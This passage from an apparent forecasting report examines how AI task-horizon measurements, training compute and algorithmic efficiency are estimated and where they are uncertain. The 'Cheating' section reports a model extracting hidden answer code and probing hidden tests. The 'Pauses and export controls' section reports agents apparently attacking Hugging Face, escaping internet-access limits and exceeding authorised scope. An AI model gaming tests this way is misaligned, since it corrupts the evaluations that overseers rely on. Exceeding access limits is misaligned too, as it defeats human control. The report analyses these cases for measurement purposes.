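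How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. In the small model, a factor of 5 shifts every date by 304 days, and a factor of 18 shifts it by 546. As part of defining the target, a forecaster has to say whether "16 hours" means 16 hours for a newcomer or for someone who knows the code, which better timing would not settle.

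The kind of task can matter as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, coding agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Extending the logistic curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of only about two hours. Seven months earlier, METR had put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

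For a forecast about research inside AI companies, Naam is probably right that METR's figure is too high a starting point. But the figure can also be too low. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed coding tasks that take people weeks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* identifies the system that rebuilt a 16,000-line program on MirrorCode as Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon on METR's main suite.

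### Cheating

An AI system can pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as passes gives more than 270. The difference between 11.3 and 71 hours is 2.65 doublings, or about 347 days at a doubling time of 131 days. At 270 hours, the system would already be past the one-month target.

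Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had tried honestly. Marking the attempt as a failure assumes the model would have failed, so the estimate is likely to be too low, while counting it as a pass assumes the model would have succeeded. Discarding the attempt assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but this left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the interval became 13 to 11,400 hours. That range covers nearly ten doublings, or a difference of three and a half years in forecast dates. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

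A forecaster can remove part of this uncertainty by stating that only work within the task's rules counts. That settles how to score a cheating attempt, but not whether the system could have done the task without cheating.

### Harnesses and elicitation

In January METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR compared the two on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 had a shorter horizon in Inspect, 78 minutes compared with 94 in Vivaria. Some of these differences come from chance variation between runs, but o3 and GPT-4o did better in Vivaria by more than chance would easily explain. On the newer tasks, each of the three systems METR compared had almost the same horizon in both.

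METR found no significant difference when it tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, although critics have suspected a larger effect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* originally objected that METR did not use Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, and was later corrected to mention METR's test. A system that depends more on its tools could still give a different result.

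The amount of reasoning that testers let a model write out can greatly affect its measured capability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 8 minutes to an hour when it must answer without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The post uses different tasks from METR's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a horizon measured this way would be a poor starting point for a forecast about systems that can write out their reasoning.

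Poor elicitation mostly makes a score too low, since testers can easily miss something a system can do and often have little time to look for it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. The uncertainty range around an estimate from such a test should extend further above the estimate than below it, unless cheating has inflated the score.

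### Faulty and public tasks

When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its original suite and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a system could easily cheat. It also added 73 tasks. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Such a revision changes both the starting level and the trend, so a forecaster should take the level and the doubling time from the same version of the suite.

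Questions or answers from public tasks may end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it across widely used tests. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but it lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The difference probably isn't due to contamination, though it looks that way. Almost all of it comes from a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model has to make something run better, and Opus 4.6 generally does well on such tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. A handful of tasks can apparently change a time horizon by that much without contamination.

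The cases are easier to compare in days, using the same 131-day doubling time:

| What differs | Two readings for one system | Doublings apart | Shift in every date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the resampled interval | Mythos Preview: 8.5 or 55 hours | 2.69 | 353 days |
| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 or 71 hours | 2.65 | 347 days |
| Public tasks left out or kept | Opus 4.6: 7 h 11 min or 11 h 59 min | 0.74 | 97 days |
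| Task lengths corrected for noise or not | Opus 4.6: 7 h 38 min or 11 h 59 min | 0.65 | 85 days |
| Old or new task suite | GPT-5: 138 or 214 minutes | 0.63 | 83 days |
| Harness | Sonnet 4.5: 122 or 164 minutes | 0.43 | 56 days |
| Failures on short tasks removed or kept | Opus 4.6: 9 or 12 hours | 0.42 | 54 days |

Adding up the last column would count some errors twice. For example, the public-task row mostly measures the chance that a few tasks suit one model unusually well, which the resampled interval already includes.

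### Systems outsiders cannot test

Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, including results for three unreleased models that were better than any public one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a document accompanying one of Anthropic's public models estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Omitting those models had therefore affected the apparent trend as well as the starting level.

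The small model's target excludes unreleased systems. A forecast that includes them would start too low if it relied on the public record. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a company's internal model that is four months ahead of the public one would have nearly twice its horizon.

Published measurements also lag behind public systems. METR tested Mythos Preview in March and added it to its chart on 8 May. The same version of the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

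### What better measurement costs

Adding more long tasks, with human times for each, would reduce this uncertainty most, but timing them takes many hours of skilled work. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer task sets succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful times for one 16-hour task would take about six attempts, or roughly 94 hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Fifty such tasks would take about 4,700 hours, nearly twice what METR spent timing the whole original suite. For a month-long task, three successful times would take close to 1,000 hours and still leave the estimated length uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, for an 80% range.

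Testing the AI systems is cheaper, but it takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, which involves about 1,000 runs, and several people check the runs that look like cheating. To limit contamination, Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some tests under strict access controls and writing new questions as often as every month, which requires continuous funding.

Companies control access to their unreleased systems and attach conditions to it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report on its research and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Other forecasters can use METR's conclusions but cannot check how it reached them.

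A forecaster with no budget for testing can still enter h₀ as a range and avoid basing it on the newest system alone. Even a well-funded test suite may not stay useful for long. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026 and already described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

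## Forecasting training compute

The small model assumes that developers keep increasing the training compute of their largest models fivefold a year. That rate comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *Trends in AI* (2026) reports growth of 5× a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time. In a summary of its findings, Epoch AI adds a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. That interval covers only uncertainty about the past rate. The forecast's driving-force uncertainty is about whether the growth will continue.

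### Five factors

The compute of one training run, C, is a product:

C = M × w × L × q × u

M is the developer's annual spending on computing for research and development (R&D). The training run uses a share w of that computing for L years. A dollar buys q operations on chips running at full speed, and u is utilisation, the fraction of full speed that the run achieves.

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing and gives 40% of that computing to one run for three months. The run costs $500 million. An Nvidia H800 chip can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at $2 an hour a dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 30% utilisation, the run performs 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to convert operations into dollars.

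Because the factors multiply, their growth rates in doublings per year add. According to Epoch, training costs grow 3.5× a year (1.81 doublings) and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× (0.58 doublings). Together they give 2.38 doublings, or 5.2× a year, close to the 5× that Epoch measures directly. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020.

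An earlier Epoch AI analysis divided the same growth differently, into the speed of each chip, which grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips (1.69×) and the length of training runs (1.53×). The product is 3.6× a year, below the 4.17× growth in compute in the same data, because many models lacked a figure for one of the three factors.

### Factors that move together

Growth rates add, but their variances don't add so simply. For two factors with growth rates x and y,

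Var(x + y) = Var(x) + Var(y) + 2 Cov(x, y)

The covariance term is zero only if growth in spending and growth in operations per dollar are uncorrelated. If their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.2 doublings a year, respectively, the standard deviation of their sum is 0.54 with no correlation, 0.64 with a correlation of +0.6, and 0.41 with a correlation of −0.6.

Real links between the factors run in both directions. Heavy spending, for example, can push up prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and suggests that buying by Anthropic and OpenAI probably caused it. If the price of every chip a developer rented rose that much, the developer's operations per dollar would grow by about 15% in a year instead of 49%.

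Other links make the factors rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips for Anthropic's use, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of it. Google similarly backs part of the rent on five data centres. Lenders for both the chips and the data centres ultimately rely on Anthropic's business, so if its revenue fell short of their expectations, funding for both would probably dry up at the same time.

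Denain and Wu estimated training costs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each of 50,000 draws, they used one price per chip-hour and one utilisation figure for all the models, because both depend largely on shared market conditions. If they had drawn these separately for each model, high and low errors would have cancelled out and the total would have looked too certain. For nine models of equal cost, the apparent error in the total would have been a third of its proper size.

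### Spending

In early April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put 2026 capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. After their first-quarter results, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned spending at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion.

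Such spending is easy to predict a few months ahead. In February 2026 Epoch forecast $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The newsletter's projection of over $1 trillion for 2027 is much less certain. According to a June finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five large companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and growth beyond that point depends more on lenders.

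Capital spending is only a rough guide to M, because it includes buildings and the companies use much of the capacity for other things. Figures for the developers are a better guide. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, compared with 3.5× for training costs.

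### Share, utilisation and run length

AI developers use most of their R&D compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, rather than for the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 and, in roughly the following year, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. In the formula, these percentages are the sum of w × L over a company's final runs. A developer that raised its share from 10% to 20% would double its training compute without spending more, an increase equal to five months of growth at the 5× trend. Three companies are too few to show which way the share is moving.

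Epoch had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, which suggested growth of about 1.1× a year. Utilisation could also fall if spending shifts to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Chips run less efficiently while the model generates those attempts. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. Even with the higher range, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys only about half as many operations as a dollar spent on ordinary training.

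Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and it expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. If the trend continues, developers will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing else makes up the difference, growth in training compute would slow from 5× to 3.6× a year.

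### The 2024 study of limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether it was physically possible for training compute to keep growing 4× a year until the end of the decade. For each of four possible constraints, it estimated the supply in 2030, then calculated the largest training run that supply would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
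|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays between steps that must follow one another) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

To estimate the power available for one training run in 2030, for example, Epoch started with the capacity of American data centres, about 40 GW, which growth of 15% a year would raise to about 90 GW. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch guessed that the largest company would get 33% of this and could devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that 4× growth would reach, would need about 6 GW after expected gains in efficiency. Epoch concluded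 that such a run was likely to be feasible and that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips.

The tightest constraint limits the size of a training run, so a run of a given size can be likely to meet each constraint but much less likely to meet all of them. If four independent constraints each had a 90% chance of allowing the run, the chance that all four would allow it would be 66%. The actual constraints aren't independent, however, because the estimates for power and chips depend on the same guesses about run length and about how much of the supply one company can get.

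Epoch has since revised the growth rate to 5×, and run length has grown about 40% a year rather than the 20% in the 2024 study. In April 2025, Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, later forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. AI drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, so the estimate of 30 GW for the United States in 2030 was probably too low.

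The 2024 study also did not consider whether anyone would fund the training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 follow-up commissioned by Google DeepMind, does consider investment. It projects training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a departure from the trend. The August 2026 study of Anthropic's debt concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

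### Chips and power since then

The compute used for a single training run can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while the run uses a small share of that supply. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with about 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. For example, Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

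According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. Once runs stop getting longer, that share would double every year if training compute grew 5× a year and capacity grew 2.5×. It would reach 26%, the 2024 study's guess at the most one run could use, in about three and a half years.

The same limit applies to a company's total compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

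Training compute is easier to forecast for the next two years. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so permits and satellite images already show many of the sites that will matter in 2028. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would reach about 6 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, so the trend will break unless someone builds a larger site than Hyperion. Developers could still link several sites for one training run.

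### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute can also fall below its trend because developers find a better use for the money. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next such increase at about 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

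Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of data and then post-train it, for example with reinforcement learning. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods produced models that reason at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks competition left it too little time for the experiments and data this required.

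OpenAI's projected R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who had predicted spending (M) perfectly would still have been wrong about training compute (C), because OpenAI put a smaller share of the money into the final training run.

Epoch expected training compute to return to its trend. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level as pre-training in eight months, and every further increase would then be expensive.

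Growth of 5× a year describes the models with the most training compute, which aren't always the best models. Epoch notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is at most 0.63 doublings a year. If the past value of c is 0.63, the small model needs s = 1.26 to fit METR's trend, and a return to 5× growth would then shorten the horizon's doubling time from 131 days to 74. That is probably too fast, because much of the progress in those years came from better post-training. A forecaster can easily make this mistake by taking past compute growth from the leading models and future growth from the models with the most compute.

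### Gaps in the record

Past training compute is also uncertain. In May 2026 Epoch described its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. Its summary of findings still lists Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the trend of 5× per year, a record run in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Because there is no larger public estimate for a closed 2026 model, the compute used in the largest run today is uncertain by about three doublings.

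Estimates of a whole company's computing power are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranged from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Training compute can also be defined in different ways. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, a forecaster has to decide whether the compute used to train the large model counts towards the smaller one's total.

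### Pauses and export controls

In 2026 OpenAI interrupted its training for safety reasons. After finding in July that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused training more widely, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

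In the small model, if training compute stops growing while efficiency keeps improving, later forecast dates slip by c/(c + a), or 59%, of the length of the stop. A two-week stop therefore delays them by about eight days and a six-month stop by about three and a half months, unless developers catch up afterwards. If a company instead shelves a release, it has already done the training, but the best public system stays the same until the next release, so a target that counts only public systems can be delayed by that whole interval.

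OpenAI paused because of what its systems had done. If more capable systems cause more incidents, pauses become more likely as capability rises, so they are not a purely external input to the forecast. A simulation that assigns pauses at random would then put too few of them in the futures where progress is fastest.

Export controls can affect several factors at once, and can reduce utilisation, u, even if the number of chips stays the same. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with American limits. It matches the H100's top speed but has worse memory and slower connections, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it than Epoch normally does. The small model follows the best public system from any country, so controls on China affect it mainly if a Chinese developer would otherwise lead or if the controls leave more chips for American developers.

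### Distributions and scenarios

A forecaster can describe a driver with a probability distribution or with scenarios. In a 2023 model of when AI might transform the economy, Epoch AI used distributions. It drew a growth rate for spending on the largest run at random and then limited the result to a share of world output:

κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l))

Here v is spending without the limit and l is the limit. The formula hardly changes v when v is far below l, and gives a result close to l when v is far above it. Epoch was very unsure of the limit, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output.

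The 80% interval for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year until October 2023, when Epoch replaced it with 146% to 246%, which does not overlap with the old interval. Epoch made the change after deciding to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. Its current figure for growth in training costs, 3.5× a year, or 250% growth, is just above the newer interval.

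Distributions still have advantages over scenarios. A forecaster can combine distributions into one overall range and later score them against what happened. Someone who sees three scenarios without probabilities can't tell whether the earliest date has a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance, and may take the middle scenario as the forecast.

Scenarios suit drivers of training compute that depend on a few decisions, with no useful record of how often similar decisions have been made. A government ban on large training runs is one example, since any probability given for it would be mostly guesswork. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask how capability would develop under different investment or diplomatic conditions, so that decision-makers can see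 what their choices would change.

It makes sense to use distributions for chip performance per dollar, utilisation and the next few quarters of capital spending, where past variation is a fair guide. Export rules, long pauses and a collapse in funding are better treated as scenarios, with distributions for the other factors inside each one. Epoch AI sets "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios beside a median projection when it forecasts how many large models developers will train. For the small model, three scenarios starting from 16 hours might look like this:

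| Scenario | Growth in training compute | c | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 5× a year | 2.32 | 443 days | 2.5 years |
| Runs grow only as fast as new chip capacity | 2.5× a year | 1.32 | 596 days | 3.4 years |
| Runs stop growing | None | 0 | 1,093 days | 6.2 years |

Someone who needs a single probability can weight the scenarios. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give a 60% chance of a one-month horizon within 500 days and a 90% chance within 600 days. Readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own without recalculating any dates. The dates in the last row are probably too early, because they assume that efficiency keeps tripling every year even though researchers need computing power for the experiments behind those gains.

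## Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress

In the small model, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so a = 1.58 doublings per year. Published estimates range from about 2× to 60× a year. Some of that spread is parametric uncertainty, and the rest arises because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

### The scaling law

To work out how much training methods have improved, researchers need to know how much a model would have gained from extra compute alone. Many start from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

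L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the usual measure of a language model's prediction error. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B set the size of the errors from a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

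For example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. With constants from a later fit, E is 1.817, the model's limited size adds 0.081 and its limited data adds 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97.

### An interval that was too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs to work out how a developer should split a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Under the formula, the best model size grows in proportion to C^p, where C is training compute and p = β/(α + β). If p is 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their interval for p was 0.454 to 0.455.

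Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Chinchilla Scaling* by reading the position and colour of each point in one of the original charts. From 240 runs, they estimated p at 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would have required 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

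The narrow interval came from a software setting. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value made the program stop searching for better constants too early. They had computed the interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs. Those searches also stopped early, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked very certain. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, later decoded 115 points from a different chart in the Hoffmann paper and found a width of about 0.045, so errors in reading the first chart are unlikely to explain the result.

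The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit supports the 20 that Chinchilla used. The refit did not change the main finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. A forecaster can catch this sort of mistake by checking whether the number of observations could support the stated precision.

The refit also shows why the constants should not be varied one at a time. It raises B from 411 to 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293, but it also changes E and β, and the changes largely offset each other. For 100 billion tokens, E plus the data term is 2.00 with the original constants and 2.01 with the new ones.

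Epoch AI's 2023 forecast of transformative AI gave the coefficient B a mean of 411 and a standard deviation of 25, which puts the later estimate 67 standard deviations from the mean. This probably did little harm to the forecast, because it also gave the exponent β a standard deviation of 0.05. At a trillion tokens, a change of that size in β alters the data term by a factor of four, while a change of 25 in B alters it by 6%.

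### Adding a time trend

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the scaling law to measure progress in methods. They assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a base year. The constants α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of progress in using parameters and data. Replacing N and D with N_eff and D_eff in the scaling law makes the loss fall over time even if nobody trains a larger model.

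Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. If their doubling times are T_N and T_D, the doubling time of effective compute is 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D). For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

The study is now dated, since it covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. It gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard text datasets, and about 231 of the models had all the necessary information. It then compared around 90 versions of the formula by fitting each version to all the models but one, predicting the result for the omitted model, and repeating this for every model.

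The preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which matches the 2× to 6× a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pooling the ten best versions hardly changed the central estimate, at 7.8 months, but widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year. Most of the extra width comes from structural uncertainty, which an interval from a single fitted formula leaves out.

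Some alternative versions let the exponents change over time, so that new methods helped large models more than small ones. These versions predicted the held-out results almost as well as the preferred version, so the data could not show whether a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale.

### Later estimates

In a later paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score. They calculated it for 179 models from results on 38 benchmarks and related it to compute:

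capability = k ln F + b

The estimate assumes that a model's capability equals k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that the same developer trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

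The estimate divides by k inside an exponent, so small errors in k change the result substantially. The k of 0.20 from LLaMA 2 implies progress of 4× a year, while the k of 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×. The paper questions the LLaMA 3.1 figure but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to drop it, and gives a full range of 1× to 50×. Much of the uncertainty in this estimate therefore comes from twelve models.

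*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, uses fewer assumptions. For each of several capability levels, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the compute they needed. The median line shows the required compute falling by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by the author, gives a factor of about 60.

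Trend lines for algorithmic progress often rest on a few points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by someone who co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 papers, gives an example of the absurd results this can produce. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that pace for a year would imply an improvement by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

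One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 16× to 26× a year was a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls, but too high for algorithmic progress, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the benchmarks than older ones. The newsletter's own best guess is 10× a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though its author says the guess might change from one day to the next.

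### Gains that grow with compute

All of these estimates use records of already-trained models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead experimented on a small transformer, the design behind most current language models. They changed one component at a time back to an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

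They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network it largely replaced. At small scale, the new methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7. The total stayed below 100× even with generous estimates for methods they had not tested. The 2024 paper's trend implies about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, although no pair of models in its data shows a gain that large.

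Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 352. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues had found multiplied this gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiplied it by about 2.6. The total gain since 2012 was about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to transformers and the rebalancing of model size and data, the two changes whose benefit depends on compute.

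The estimated rate depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers, each with the same added improvement. Their efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at 2× when compared with an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

This raises a structural question about the small model, in which a and c are separate. If larger training runs cause most of the measured gain in efficiency, a will fall when c falls. As an extreme case, suppose 88% of a depended on growing compute. If compute stopped growing, only 0.19 of the 1.58 yearly doublings in efficiency would remain, and the horizon would double 0.14 times a year instead of 1.13.

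That is probably too pessimistic. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result relies on extending two fitted lines across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better data, post-training and everything since 2023. But treating *a* as completely independent of compute is probably too optimistic.

### Different definitions

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | a (doublings per year) |
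|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023, at the scale of each year's models | 2.1× | 1.07 |
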